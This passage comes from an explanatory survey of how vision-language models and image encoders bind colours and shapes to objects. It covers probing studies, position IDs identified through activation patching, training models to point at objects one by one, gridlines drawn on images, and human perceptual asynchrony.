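The quadratic probe, which can multiply pairs of numbers from the vector, did nearly as well as the much larger network. Huang and colleagues also tried a version that used the same weights for red in every red object, the same weights for square in every square, and so on, and it lost only 2.4 bits. The summary token's code therefore has some regularity across combinations, which seems to conflict with the view of Uselis and colleagues that pretrained encoders treat each combination as a special case. The two findings may still be compatible, since Huang and colleagues trained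 their probes on all 64 kinds of object.

The result for the patch tokens depends heavily on location. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight for each possible object, and when the object was present, the token with the most weight was almost always on it. If a token covers part of a red square and nothing else, reading "red" and "square" from that token is enough to pair them. The objects in these images never overlapped, which made the pairing easier.

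Huang and colleagues also lowered the camera in 3D scenes so that more objects blocked one another, and the share of binding information fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. These figures come from the summary token combined with an average of the patch tokens, so they don't show how much the full set of tokens would lose. For CLIP, raising the image resolution from 224 to 336 pixels increased the share from 47.7% to 56.4% on coloured shapes, so some of the missing information was visual detail that the encoder never received.

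VLMs that answer in text usually receive the patch tokens, so they aren't limited by what the summary token loses. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* points out that the usual designs have no component for binding and leave it to the language model's attention.

### Information present and information used

An image's pixels contain all of its binding information. Huang and colleagues prove that the layers of a deterministic model can preserve or lose this information but never add to it. We therefore learn little from finding it in an encoder. It is more useful to know how simple a probe can be and still extract it.

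Probes can also extract information that a model never learned to represent. When Uselis and colleagues ran probes on untrained encoders with random weights, the probes identified the objects in 71% of images and 60% of captions, compared with 96% and 100% for CLIP. Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders only to recognise which features were present, and linear probes still identified the right colour 66% of the time from images and 85% from captions. Such networks evidently preserve enough of their input for a probe to work out some of the pairings, so the evidence of learning is how much better probes do on CLIP than on these networks.

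A poor probe result is also ambiguous, because the probe may miss information that is there. If Huang and colleagues had tried only a linear probe, they would have found less than 1% of the binding information in a vector that holds at least 40% of it.

A probe can accurately detect information that the model doesn't use. CLIP's vectors contain information about which attributes belong to which objects, but its own comparison of images with captions mostly doesn't use it. A probe could therefore mislead us about access unity, which depends on what a system's own processes can use. The patient R.M. may be a human parallel, because his response times suggested a pairing that he failed to report.

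Reading the patch tokens instead of the summary doesn't automatically recover the lost binding information. The simplest method in *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares every word of a caption with every patch and pools the similarities, and it did worse than ordinary CLIP on one benchmark. "Red" and "square" each match some patch well whether or not the caption pairs them correctly, so the method detects which features are present without assigning them to objects.

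Song and colleagues then gave each word and each patch a limited amount of weight to share out, so a patch that went mostly to one word was less available to the others. Accuracy on the attribute captions of Yuksekgonul and colleagues rose from 61.6% to 63.5%, and on captions about relations between objects from 53.8% to 57.2%. When Song and colleagues erased which word went with which patch but kept the total weight of each, accuracy on relations fell by about a point, while accuracy on attributes rose by nearly a point. The initial gain on attributes therefore seems to come from something other than assigning words to patches.

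### Contours as one source of binding

A patch often covers only part of an object, so an encoder also has to group the patches that belong to the same object. Grouping patches is a different task from pairing a colour with a shape, but the pairing often depends on it. For example, a token on the edge of a square can represent "square" only if it has received information from tokens along the rest of the outline.

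Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, tested whether vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2, use continuous contours for this. People tend to see elements that form a smooth line as parts of one thing, a principle that psychologists call Gestalt continuity. The images contained two identical blobs, so neither colour nor shape could distinguish them. A probe took the vectors x and y of two patches and estimated the probability that they belonged to the same blob:

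P(same object) = σ(x W yᵀ + b)

where σ converts any number into a probability, and the probe learns the matrix W and the constant b. The researchers then broke up the outlines, either by rotating each patch or by exchanging the positions of the patches on an object. The probes generally did worse on these images, but still far better than the 50.1% that a constant answer would achieve. Continuity helps, and so do other cues such as closeness. Part of the decline could also have come from the unfamiliar look of the scrambled images, since the probes had trained only on whole blobs.

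Tartaglini and Lepori found firmer evidence in the encoders' attention heads. They slid one patch of a blob's edge so that its outline moved into and then out of line with its neighbours. In some heads, attention from the neighbouring patches to this one peaked when the outlines lined up, and was much weaker when the patch had the same content but the wrong rotation. Most of these heads were in the first four layers, and largely the same heads responded to open curves and to objects in photographs.

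To test whether the heads contribute to binding, Tartaglini and Lepori replaced the output of the five most sensitive heads with its average, which removes information specific to a particular image. At the layers where the effect was most selective, the probes lost more accuracy on whole blobs than on scrambled ones. Removing random heads often had a less selective effect. Unlike a probe alone, this intervention changes the encoder's processing. But the researchers measured its effect with another probe, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that relied on the encoder would start to misjudge objects.

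## How a model keeps track of objects by position

Probes show that patch tokens hold most of the information about which features belong together, but they don't show whether a model uses it. To test this, researchers change a model's internal vectors while it is running and check whether its answer changes. These experiments suggest that VLMs distinguish objects by their positions. The model first locates the relevant object, then retrieves the features at that position, so an imprecise or incorrect position can lead it to retrieve the wrong features.

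### Binding IDs in text

Researchers first found this kind of mechanism in text-only models, which have to bind when a passage mentions several people or things. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short passages saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lived in.

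The models turned out to mark each name and its country with matching labels, which Feng and Steinhardt call binding IDs. The vector for a word is roughly the sum of its content and its label. For the k-th pair,

name vector = f(name) + b_k

country vector = g(country) + c_k

To answer a question about Alice, the model retrieves the country whose label matches hers. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on Meta's LLaMA 30B by swapping the two countries' labels and leaving the rest of each vector unchanged. The model then placed Alice in Bangkok, and its accuracy on the original passage fell from 99% or more to 3% or less. When they also swapped the names' labels, so that the pairs matched again, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

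Labels can also be too similar. When Feng and Steinhardt gave the two pairs labels that lay close together, accuracy dropped to about 50%, no better than guessing. Long lists seem to cause a related problem. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models and found that they look up a pair partly by its place in the list. In a list of 20 groups, this worked well at the beginning and the end, but in the middle it determined only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from neighbouring places. The models compensate by also using the words themselves to find the right group.

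### Finding the missing object

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* looks for similar labels in VLMs. The first version, from June 2025, covered only Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with 28 layers. The version Assouel and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference covers seven open models from the Qwen and LLaVA families.

The models had to complete a description that left out one object. For an image of a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, the text might mention the square and the circle and then break off after "and a". The model should continue with "green triangle". According to Assouel and colleagues, it does this in three steps:

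1. For each object in the text, the model uses the object's features to find it in the image, and retrieves its position.
2. At the last word of the text, the model works out the position of an object that the text has not mentioned.
3. It uses this position to find the right patch tokens and copies the colour and shape from them.

A position ID is the model's internal code for a position. It contains no information about colour or shape, so the same ID can stand for any object in that position.

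The vectors at the last word of the text fit this account. In layer 19 of Qwen2-VL, they group by the missing object's position, regardless of its features. By layer 27, they group by colour and shape, and the vectors for different positions overlap.

### Activation patching

To test whether the model uses these positions, Assouel and colleagues turned to activation patching, which means copying part of a model's internal activity from one run into another. An example with two triangles shows how it works:

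1. The image has an orange triangle on the left and a purple one on the right. The text is "There is an orange triangle and a", and the model continues with "purple".
2. The researchers run the model again with the same text, but with the triangles on opposite sides. The right answer is still "purple". They save the output of certain attention heads at the last word.
3. They return to the first image and replace the output of those heads with the saved output.

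If the heads carry the colour of the missing triangle, the patch should make no difference, because that colour was purple both times. If they carry its position, the patch inserts "left", where the purple triangle was in the second image. The orange triangle is on the left in the first image, so the model should answer "orange". Neither run would give this answer without the patch, so the patch can't simply have copied it from the second image's run.

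Different patches isolate the heads responsible for each step. The table lists the predicted answers and the layers where Assouel and colleagues found most of these heads in Qwen2-VL.

| Step | Second image | Where they patch | Predicted answer | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the position of the listed object | Triangles on opposite sides | Words for the listed object | Orange | 12–16 |
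| Select the position of the missing object | Triangles on opposite sides | Last word | Orange | 18–19 |
| Retrieve the features | Purple triangle now pink | Last word | Pink | 20–27 |

They scored each head by how far its patch moved the model towards the predicted answer:

s = (patched score for predicted answer − patched score for original answer) − (the same difference without the patch)

The scores here are the numbers a model computes for each possible next word before converting them to probabilities. If "orange" was 4 points behind "purple" before the patch and 1 point behind afterwards, then s = −1 − (−4) = 3. A head can therefore have a high s without changing the model's answer by itself.

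*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) also finds that a small number of heads connect words to places in an image. Switching off the 20 most important ones, about 2% of all heads, reduced accuracy at locating a described object by up to 80 percentage points, while switching off 20 random heads had a negligible effect.

Assouel and colleagues also switched off heads while Qwen2.5-VL-32B listed and counted coloured shapes. The model never gave the right count without the 250 heads, out of 2,560, that scored highest for the three steps. But it was still right almost 70% of the time without the 500 lowest-scoring heads. This is weaker evidence that counting depends on position IDs, because the lowest-scoring heads may do little in any task, and a model that can't name the objects can't write the list the instructions asked for.

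### Swapping two objects' position IDs

In a more direct test, described in the first version of the paper, Qwen2-VL-7B was given an image of four objects in a 2 by 2 grid, each with its own colour and shape, and had to name the colour of a given shape. If an attention head's query contains a position ID, the keys of the patch tokens must contain position IDs too for the head to match them.

The researchers calculated the average difference between the keys at two positions, A and B, over many images:

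D = average of (key at B − key at A)

They then added D to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from the keys of the object at B. This swapped the objects' position IDs but left their colour information in place. When they did this in layers 21 to 28, the model named the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of positions. The swap was much less effective in the earlier layers, where the model is not yet fetching features.

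The model would now answer a question about the circle's colour with the colour of another object, such as the square, which is a binding error. The process that wrote the answer still had access to the colours and shapes in the image, but it used information from the wrong place. So a model can make binding errors without any division between its representations of the two objects, or between colour and shape. The researchers caused these errors, so the experiment does not show that binding errors usually arise this way.

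The conference version repeated the test with a similar colour question in six models, and the exchange was again highly effective. The researchers changed the keys before the model applied its built-in position code to them, so the exchange did not just overwrite that code.

In the Qwen models, a position ID mainly represents where an object is relative to the others. Assouel and colleagues placed groups of four objects in different corners of a 3 by 3 grid so that one object was always in the centre. The centre object's ID changed with its place in the group, for example from top left to bottom right, although its place in the grid stayed the same. The LLaVA models showed this pattern less clearly.

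The mechanism also seems to work outside simple grids. In realistic computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals, Assouel and colleagues edited position IDs and got all seven models to name the other animal's colour more than 79% of the time. That figure is from the best of many settings for edit strength and number of heads. IDs taken from the description task also improved five models' answers to questions such as which colour was directly above a given object, so the models seem to use the same IDs for different tasks.

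*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar code in 11 models. When a question asks whether a dog is to the left of a cat, the vector for the word "dog" comes to include the dog's location in the image. Changing this location in the vector reversed a median of about 64% of the models' answers about photographs. Random vectors of the same size reversed 29.5%, so part of the effect probably comes from disturbing the model in any way.

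### Objects that share features

Assouel and colleagues then examined what happens to position IDs in images where models make more errors. They compared grids of objects with varied features to grids where objects shared features. In the 3 by 3 version, the varied grid had nine colours and nine shapes, each used once, while the other had three colours and three shapes in all nine combinations.

Position IDs were weaker when the objects shared features, for both the objects in the text and the missing object. The first version of the paper does not settle on a cause, but the conference version suggests that the cause is interference when the model retrieves the positions of the listed objects.

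This step would be harder in the other grid. In the varied grid, a model can find the red circle by looking for anything red. In the other grid, it has to find the only object that is both red and a circle, which is a small conjunction search. To see the effect on attention weights, suppose that each object is one token and that a token's match with the words "red circle" increases by 2 for each feature they share. The red circle then contributes exp(4) ≈ 54.6 to the denominator of the weights, an object with one of the two features contributes exp(2) ≈ 7.4, and any other object contributes exp(0) = 1.

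| Grid | Objects with one matching feature | Weight on the red circle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3, all different | 0 | 54.6 / 62.6 = 87% |
| 3 by 3, shared features | 4 | 54.6 / 88.2 = 62% |
| 4 by 4, all different | 0 | 54.6 / 69.6 = 78% |
| 4 by 4, shared features | 6 | 54.6 / 107.9 = 51% |

The head retrieves a weighted average of positions, and in the last row almost half the weight is on the wrong objects. Real models have many heads and may do much better. But the example shows how one connected process could become less accurate both when there are more objects and when they share features. This kind of interference also fits the finding by Haputhanthri and colleagues that attention strayed to similar distractors.

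The models' position IDs were weaker in one kind of grid than in the other. The distance between objects matters in Ashby and colleagues' theory of human binding errors, but it can't explain this difference because both kinds of grid had the same spacing.

To test whether weak IDs cause errors, Assouel and colleagues replaced them with stronger ones. They averaged the model's internal activity over varied grids in which the missing object was in a given place. They then inserted this average while the model processed a grid with shared features whose missing object was in the same place. The first two rows of the table come from the first version of the paper, and the rest come from the conference version. The last column shows the improvement divided by the original gap between the two kinds of grid.

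| Model | Varied features | Shared features | Shared features, IDs replaced | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 3 by 3 grid | 99% | 89% | 94% | 50% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 4 by 4 grid | 79% | 59% | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |

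Weak position IDs seem to cause some of the errors, because replacing good ones should have made little difference. But the replacement recovered about half of the loss at best, and much less in some models. The rest may come from the step that fetches the features. The replacement IDs, which were averaged over other images, may also have been poor substitutes, especially in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which made many errors even when the features varied.

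These errors are probably not illusory conjunctions in the usual sense. The grids with shared features contained every combination of their colours and shapes, so a wrong answer made of features in the image would name an object that was there and that the text had already listed. The model may have joined a colour to the wrong shape, or it may have lost track of which objects the text had covered. The colour question from the swapping experiment would separate these possibilities better, because naming the square's colour when asked about the circle is clearly a binding error. Researchers could check whether weak position IDs predict such errors in an unmodified model.

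### Where the position signal comes from

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* shows how the language model uses positions, but not which part of the VLM computes them first. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, using five open models: three Qwen models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and Mistral's Pixtral-12B. Most of their images showed three items in a row or column, and a typical question asked for the colour of the square to the left of the green one.

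They first patched the whole vector at the last word of the question. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patches up to layer 19 had no effect. Patches in layers 20 to 22 transferred a position, so the model named the colour at that position in the original image. From layer 23 on, patches transferred the colour itself. All five models showed the same sequence, which supports the claim that the models find an object's position before its features.

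Cui and colleagues then trained probes to read an object's place in the row from its tokens as they left the vision encoder. The probes were almost perfect. They also gave consistent results for background tokens, which they had not been trained on. In a row of three squares, the background above and below the left square carried the code for "left", so the code for each position covered a vertical strip of the image.

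To test whether the language model uses these strips, the researchers swapped the position information of the left and right squares while keeping the colours in place. The answer changed reliably when they swapped the whole strips, but not when they swapped only the tokens on the squares. In most of the models, swapping the strips worked in the vectors that the language model receives from the vision encoder, before any of its own layers had processed them.

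The language model can also work out positions by itself. Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's position information by replacing the image tokens. Each square's tokens came from an image of a square of the same colour alone in the middle, and the background tokens came from an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60%, where chance was 33%, though the unnatural input may account for part of the drop. Patching only the squares' tokens then did change the answer, in layers 11 to 20, so the language model must have formed its own position code there.

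Cui and colleagues conclude that position information comes mainly from the encoder, with the language model as a backup. Pixtral is an exception because its language model seems to build the position code itself, which may be why Pixtral answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly.

A VLM can therefore have two sources of position information in different parts of the model. Both contribute to the same vector at the last word, and one can partly replace the other, which is a reason not to treat them as divided. The backup also shows a limit of these interventions, because they can reveal a route that the model is able to use even if it rarely depends on that route normally.

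### Strengthening the signal in photographs

If errors come from a weak position signal, strengthening it should correct them. Cui and colleagues asked models about everyday photographs, for example whether a dog was to the left or the right of a newspaper. They took the directions their probes had learned for each position and added them to every image token:

new token = token + α × direction

The method adds the directions for all positions to every token, with a strength set by α, so it does not require knowing where the objects are. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it with the two options in both orders.

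Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60% to 82%, and Gemma 3 4B's from 53% to 72%. The gain in Qwen2-VL-2B corrected about 55% of its errors. However, the researchers picked the α that worked best for each question, which required knowing the answers. The table shows how the share of corrected errors depends on this choice.

| How they chose α | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Best value for each question | 54.5% | 40.2% |
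| Best single value for each type of question | 42.6% | 26.8% |
| Value chosen on other questions: left or right | 32% | 22% |
| Value chosen on other questions: above or below | 38% | 29% |
| Random direction, best value for each question | 13.1% | 9.6% |

The third and fourth rows best show how well the method would work in practice, though each percentage is based on only 21 to 41 errors. These figures are still well above those for random directions under the same conditions, except on Gemma's left-or-right questions (22% against 17%). Telling the models to reason step by step was less dependable, since it raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy to 75% but lowered Gemma's.

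Cui and colleagues call these mistakes binding failures because the model has put an object in the wrong place. This is a broader use of the term than in the experiments with coloured shapes. A model that puts the dog on the wrong side of the newspaper has not necessarily given the dog any of the newspaper's features, so the results don't show how many illusory conjunctions a stronger position signal would prevent.

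### Object tokens or the whole image

The two papers disagree about where the position information is. Assouel and colleagues could redirect Qwen2-VL-7B by changing only the keys of the objects' tokens. Cui and colleagues tested the same model and found that exchanging the objects' tokens was not enough; they had to include the background too.

The tasks may explain part of the difference. Finding a circle's colour requires only the circle's position, while finding what is "to the left of the green square" requires the layout of the row, which the background tokens also represent. The interventions also differed. Assouel and colleagues changed the keys throughout the layers that fetch features. Cui and colleagues replaced whole token vectors at one layer at a time, so later layers could still use the old layout from the unchanged background tokens. Running both interventions on the same question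 would show whether either explanation is right.

The studies agree more closely about the kind of position involved. Cui and colleagues found that the vision encoder represents both an object's place in the image and its place relative to the other objects. The code that the language model forms on its own is almost entirely relative, like the position IDs that Assouel and colleagues found in the Qwen models.

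## Training a model to point at objects one at a time

A model's position IDs become weaker when objects share features. According to one theory, a code that generalises well also causes this kind of interference, which can be avoided by handling objects one at a time, as people do when they have time to look. Researchers have tried this with VLMs, either by training them to point at each object before they answer or by drawing lines on the image to guide them.

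### Why shared features limit capacity

The theory comes from Frankland and colleagues, who called it the curse of compositionality in 2021. A compositional code helps a system generalise to new combinations, but the system must then use the same units for several objects at once and keep a temporary record of which features go together. In their simulations of human memory, this record began to fail at three or four objects.

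A later version of the paper renames the theory "the curse of generalisation", because similarity within one kind of feature can cause errors too. For example, an animal with similar codes for red and orange will avoid orange berries once it has learned that red ones are poisonous, but it will also confuse the two colours more easily.

Frankland and colleagues simulated a system with 65,536 possible items, each combining one of 256 values on one dimension, such as colour, with one of 256 values on another, such as position. The system stored an item's two values together, so it couldn't lose the pairing. Given one value of an item in the current set, it had to return the other. When neighbouring values had very similar codes, its answers carried at most about 3 bits of information, enough to tell eight items apart, even with 256 items in the set. When it failed, it retrieved the wrong item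 and gave that item's value, so its answer contained a binding error even though the stored pairings were correct.

The simulation needs some noise, since a perfectly precise system could distinguish even very similar codes. But very little is enough. In an earlier version with no added noise, the computer's rounding errors still produced the limit.

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, express the trade-off in formulas. Suppose a system sees a few colours from a colour circle and treats two colours as similar if they are less than a certain distance apart. Let b be the share of the circle that it treats as similar to any given colour. The system takes two tests:

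- **Generalisation:** It sees two colours and then a new one, and has to choose which of the two is closer to the new one. If only one of them counts as similar, which happens with probability 2b(1 − b), it chooses that one and is right. Otherwise it guesses. Its accuracy is 1/2 + b(1 − b).
- **Identification:** It sees n colours and then one of them again, and has to pick out which one. It guesses among all the colours that count as similar, including the right one. Its accuracy is [1 − (1 − b)^n] / (nb).

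| Share of the circle treated as similar (b) | Generalisation | Identification, 2 colours | Identification, 4 colours | Identification, 8 colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 47% | 25% |
| 10% | 59% | 95% | 86% | 71% |

The system with the broad code generalises as well as this model allows, but it can't reliably distinguish even four colours. For large n, identification accuracy is close to 1/(nb), so doubling the number of colours roughly halves the accuracy.

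Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge that these formulas don't cover compositional codes. The formulas describe confusion between similar colours, while an illusory conjunction pairs a colour with the wrong shape. The evidence from real networks is also limited. An image classifier became worse at identifying bird species as the researchers trained it more heavily to judge which species were closely related. They tested only one side of the trade-off in two VLMs. The models had to choose which of four shapes was closest to a red cross, and they were less accurate when the distances were large.

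The interference may also depend on how a model learns. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) argues that encoders such as CLIP could represent binding efficiently, and traces their failures mainly to a training objective that barely rewards it. The encoders that Uselis and colleagues trained on more varied scenes learned to bind new combinations, though with at most two objects at a time.

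Frankland and colleagues describe two ways around the limit. With practice, a system can develop conjunctive codes for combinations it encounters often, but this is slow and doesn't help with new combinations. Serial processing works for new combinations without practice, but it takes more time.

### Evidence of interference in Qwen2.5-VL

Haputhanthri and colleagues first tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the kind of code that, according to the theory, causes binding errors. Each image showed one of four letters in one of four colours. For each of the 16 combinations, they placed the letter in 81 positions and averaged the vectors of the patches that contained it. They then measured how similar the averages were to one another. Letters that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from a compositional code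 and at 0.63 with the one expected from a conjunctive code.

A perfectly compositional model would also score 0.63, so the figure does not show that the code is partly conjunctive. The score would be this high because the two ideal patterns overlap. Suppose the compositional pattern has a similarity of 1 for identical combinations, 0.5 for those that share one feature and 0 for the rest, while the conjunctive pattern has 1 for identical combinations and 0 for all others. With 16 combinations, the correlation between these two patterns is 0.63.

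The compositional pattern also fitted better in LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.83 against 0.56) and Gemma 3 12B (0.62 against 0.46), though its fit in Gemma was much weaker. The results are good evidence that objects with shared features have overlapping representations, but a coarse code could also produce this overlap.

To see how the overlap affects attention, Haputhanthri and colleagues made search images with one target and 49 distractors. About a third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third its shape and a third neither. The model attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. Interference would have this effect, but so would a sensible search strategy, since someone looking for a green T would check green things first. The researchers averaged attention over 50 to 60 images, so the result doesn't show whether the model makes more mistakes when it attends more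 to distractors.

### How Molmo searches while it points

Molmo is a family of open VLMs trained to point at objects by writing their coordinates. When a user asks Molmo to count the people in a photograph, it writes each person's position in turn and then the total. Its training rewarded correct coordinates but did not specify where it should direct its attention, so it could in principle have written them without searching the image one object at a time.

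Haputhanthri and colleagues found that Molmo-7B does search this way. While it wrote a pair of coordinates, it attended to a single object, and the centre of attention matched the written position best in layer 19. The calculation excluded patches with less than 90% of the maximum attention, so it shows where attention peaked but not how much went elsewhere.

They then replaced the model's attention for one object with its attention for another. Molmo became more likely to write the second object's coordinates, and the effect was again strongest in layer 19. A small set of attention heads in that layer, which they named search heads, accounted for much of the effect. Qwen2.5-VL has similar heads. When the researchers stopped these heads from attending to the image, Qwen's accuracy dropped substantially. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads made little difference.

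The replacements also show how Molmo keeps its place in the image:

- When the researchers moved its attention ahead to a later object, Molmo carried on from there and skipped the objects in between.
- When they moved its attention back to an object it had already counted, Molmo did not start again from that object. It went on to the one it had been about to count.
- When they exchanged the attention for two objects, Molmo eventually continued from the counted object that was furthest along in its usual order.

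Molmo apparently follows a fixed order and keeps track of the furthest point it has reached. It did not go back for the objects it skipped, as it would have if it had kept a list of the objects still to count. It may not need to store the furthest point internally, because it can read the coordinates it has already written.

### Answering at once or pointing first

To test whether pointing improves performance, Haputhanthri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B (trained it further on particular tasks) in two ways. They trained one version to answer immediately and the other to write each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering.

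| Task | Training images | Test images | Answer at once | Point first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search among 50 objects | 1 target or none | 1 to 50 targets | Nearly perfect with 1 target, poor with more | Accurate with more targets too |
| Counting coloured shapes | 6 to 10 objects | 11 to 15 objects | Fell to 0% | Stayed accurate |
| Counting in photographs | 1 to 10 objects | 11 to 15 objects | Worse | Better, but still weak |

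(The paper's main text gives the training range for coloured shapes as 5 to 10.) In photographs, both versions had difficulty even with numbers of objects they had trained on. For the coloured shapes, the researchers also made the objects in testing more or less varied than those in training, and only the version that pointed coped with the change.

More targets should make a search easier, so the version that answered at once can't have simply learned to look for the target. It may have learned to detect an odd one out, since the target was always the only object of its kind in training. The number of objects doesn't easily explain its failure with several targets either, because every image contained 50. With one target, it was nearly perfect, even on combinations of colour and shape that had never been the target in training. A single pass was apparently enough to find one target among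 50 objects, which a strict limit of a few objects wouldn't allow.

The fall to 0% in counting is weak evidence about binding. The right answer in training was never higher than 10, so the model could learn to choose among a few small numbers. It would then be wrong about every image with 11 or more objects, even if it represented them all perfectly. The small network that Pang and colleagues trained on Go stones also couldn't name numbers higher than those in its training. The version of the model that pointed could reach larger numbers more easily because it labelled the coordinates x1, x2 and so on, and the last label gave the count.

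Numbering the objects doesn't explain all of the benefit, though. Haputhanthri and colleagues also trained several variants of the version that pointed:

- One numbered and described the objects but wrote a dot in place of each coordinate.
- Another wrote each object's description before its coordinates.
- A third wrote only a series of dots and then the count.
- A fourth pointed at the objects in random order.

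None of the variants beat the original format. The first variant did not do as well, which suggests that numbering alone is not enough. The researchers conclude that writing an object's coordinates immediately before its description helps most. This fits the evidence that models first find an object's position and then use it to retrieve the object's features.

After learning to point, Qwen2.5-VL also attended more to the target and much less to the distractors. Haputhanthri and colleagues say that pointing eliminates binding errors, but they measured whether the final answers were right, not how often either version joined the colour of one object to the shape of another. The written descriptions would make these errors easy to count for the version that pointed.

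### Drawing lines on the image

*Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* leaves the model unchanged and instead adds horizontal lines that divide the image into four numbered rows. The lines improved GPT-4o's search and counting, and reduced the average error in its descriptions of flat scenes from 1.94 to 1.62. An object with one wrong feature adds 1 to the error, and a missing object adds 2.

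The researchers also compared different kinds of lines on a subset of the flat images.

| Image given to GPT-4o | Counting accuracy | Search score (out of 1) | Description error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lines | 17% | 0.48 | 1.81 |
| Numbered rows | 32% | 0.73 | 1.61 |
| Rows without numbers | 19% | 0.70 | 1.71 |
| Columns | 17% | 0.76 | 2.00 |
| Grid | 17% | 0.72 | 2.43 |

All the lines helped with search, but only the numbered rows helped much with counting. The numbers probably let GPT-4o count each row and add up the counts. Dividing the image seems to be enough for search, perhaps because the lines make it easier to attend to one region at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gained far more in search (from 0.34 to 0.66) than in counting (from 8.5% to 10.7%). The two tasks therefore seem to be hard for partly different reasons, although researchers often treat both as tests of binding.

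GPT-4o also listed the objects more accurately when the image contained drawn rows than when the prompt told it to imagine four equal rows. Attention may explain the difference, since an analysis of Qwen2.5-VL found that the model's attention followed the rows more closely when they were visible.

The method doesn't help in every case. Llama 4's descriptions of flat scenes got worse (from 3.65 to 4.39), and Qwen2.5-VL counted objects in photographs slightly less accurately, even though its accuracy with flat shapes rose from 6% to 41%.

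The lines leave every object in the same image at the same size, so the gain can't come from extra detail. The earlier experiment didn't rule this out, because using separate images may have given each object more patch tokens.

### What the repair shows

The models improved when they went through the objects one at a time, which suggests that they could combine an object's colour with its shape, but not accurately for many objects at once. If their errors had come from a division, so that no process in the model could use colour and shape together, working serially should not have helped. The patient R.M. had something closer to that problem, since he kept making binding errors even when he had plenty of time to look.

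The argument doesn't rule out every kind of separation. A model with separate maps for colours and shapes, as in feature integration theory, would also improve when it took objects one at a time. But it would contain a process that can use both features together, so it would not be divided in the strict sense.

One objection is that the training may have created connections that the original model lacked, because Haputhanthri and colleagues updated all of Qwen2.5-VL's weights. The experiments with lines are the best reply, because they improved search and counting without any training. It also helps that Huang and colleagues found nearly all the binding information in the patch tokens of DINOv2, an encoder that nobody had trained to point, although Qwen2.5-VL uses a different encoder.

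Even before this training, Qwen2.5-VL's attention moved from object to object when Haputhanthri and colleagues told it to point, though less accurately than afterward. However, they included only the cases in which it named the right objects, and it was very poor at counting this way. The original model may have been able to search serially, but not reliably.

Training to point also gives the model much more information about each image. The model learns from the position, shape and colour of every object, while the version that answers at once learns from a single word or number. The variant that wrote descriptions before coordinates is a good control for this because it learned from the same information in a different order, and it did worse.

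A second objection is that the coordinates act as an outside aid. Someone who can't remember fifteen items may manage with pencil and paper, but this doesn't show that their memory can hold fifteen items. This comparison is compatible with the capacity account, in which the limit applies to what a system does at once. It is a bigger problem for the claim that the model is undivided, because two disconnected parts of a system could cooperate if one made marks that the other could read.

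In a VLM, though, the same layers write the coordinates and read them. The model also has to find an object before it can write where the object is, and changing Molmo's attention changed the coordinates it wrote. So the text can't first locate the object, though it probably helps the model remember which objects it has covered. The extra computation from writing more tokens doesn't fully explain the benefit either, because the variant that wrote only dots did not do as well. Some newer models hardly need the aid. Opus 4.8, for example, found conjunction targets with almost no written reasoning.

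Even if the errors come from limited capacity, the limit need not lie in one central process. Frankland and colleagues favour the view that limits arise locally, wherever two tasks or objects need the same units for different purposes. A system with several separate parts could have a limit in each, so a capacity limit alone doesn't show that a system is unified.

Interference between particular objects is more informative, because it can happen only if the system uses some of the same units for both objects. If a model represented a red square and a red circle with entirely separate units, neither should make the other harder to represent. So the extra errors that models make when objects share features are evidence against that kind of division, at least at the stage where the interference happens.

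## Colour and motion perceived out of step

In the binding errors described so far, a person or a model joins features of different objects. People can also join features that a single object had at different moments. The neuroscientist Semir Zeki took errors of this kind as evidence that human visual consciousness is divided into many parts.

### The pairing experiments

Moutoussis and Zeki (1997), in *A direct demonstration of perceptual asynchrony in vision*, showed people a pattern of squares that kept changing its colour and direction of motion. Moutoussis (2012), in *Asynchrony in Visual Consciousness and the Possible Involvement of Attention*, describes the design in more detail. The pattern alternated between red and green and between moving up and moving down, and people had to say which colour went with which direction. They could watch for as long as they needed. The researchers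 varied the timing of the colour changes relative to the changes of direction.

People paired each colour with the direction the pattern had been moving about 100 milliseconds earlier. Moutoussis and Zeki concluded that people perceive colour about 100 milliseconds sooner than direction of motion.

To see what such a lag would do, suppose that each colour and each direction lasts 250 milliseconds, and that the pattern turns red s milliseconds after it starts to move up. If people perceive motion 100 milliseconds later than colour, the share of the red period in which they see upward motion is

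1 − |s − 100| / 250

| When the pattern turns red | Red period with upward motion, on the screen | Red period with upward motion, as perceived |
|---|---|---|
| 125 ms before it starts to move up | 50% | 10% |
| At the same time | 100% | 60% |
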